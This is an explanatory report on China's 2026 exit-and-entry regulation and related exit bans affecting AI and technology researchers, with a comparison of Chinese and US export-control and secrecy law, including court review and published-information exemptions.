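On July 31, 2026, China announced a new regulation on leaving and entering the country, signed by Premier Li Qiang, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). It took effect on September 15. As translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it lets the commerce ministry and other departments impose exit bans on citizens who violate export control or technology rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. These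 bans have no stated time limit, while the other exit bans in the same article last between six months and three years. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

The regulation does not require everyone to get approval before leaving, as the lawyers 宋 and 管 point out in *841 号令深度解读* (2026). China's internet regulator also said the measures target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026).

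The state already had similar powers. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024) describes the revised law's requirement that staff with access to state secrets get permission to travel abroad. Restrictions can continue for a period after they leave the job. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, the state security ministry can also stop any citizen from leaving the country if they might harm national security once abroad, even if they have broken no rule.

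Beijing has intervened in foreign takeovers too. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots, complied with rules on technology exports and foreign investment. China blocked the deal in April.

### Anonymous reports

Most of the remaining evidence comes from unnamed sources. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. That month The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Neither report cited a published order, and the company may not have been following one.

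Press reports in March 2026 said the authorities had barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese trade-control centre, argues that the new regulation gives such bans a clear legal basis, even without a breach of export law. This reading seems too broad, because the regulation's clause on technology requires a violation of some rule, but the Counter-Espionage Law would allow bans where that clause does not.

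On September 28, 2026, Bloomberg reported that China had widened its travel limits. According to InternetUA's summary, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям зі штучного* (2026), leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had faced restrictions since early in the year. Spouses and children of certain AI and chipmaking executives now needed Beijing's permission for even a short trip abroad. Several anonymous sources described the policy and expected it to cover more people.

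None of these reports involves the state punishing someone for a safety warning. The stated worry is losing technology and talent. But a researcher who needs permission to attend a conference has fewer chances to speak privately with foreign experts, and may hesitate to offend the officials who decide whether their family can travel.

### Comparison with the United States

Chinese definitions are vaguer than American ones. Most US export rules tie information to a particular item, and even the Atomic Energy Act, which may restrict information from the moment it exists, covers only one subject. The Chinese phrase "national security or interests" is not limited to any item or subject. American officials have also used broad language, notably in the June 2026 order against Anthropic, but that order applied only to two named models.

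Courts can review less in China than in the United States. Under Chinese law, secrecy bureaus rather than judges identify state secrets. An applicant who is refused an export licence can ask for an administrative review, whose result is final, but a person fined or detained by a state security agency under the Counter-Espionage Law can go to court after such a review. US courts also defer to officials on secrecy, and Congress has excluded most BIS decisions from ordinary review. But in a criminal export case, US prosecutors must persuade a jury that the defendant acted wilfully, and the defendant can argue that the restriction violates the First Amendment.

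Among the American regimes, only the EAR clearly exempts published information, and the exemption probably covers even an unauthorised post. In China, information that has been lawfully published cannot later be classified, but an engineer who posts controlled technology without permission may break the law by posting it.
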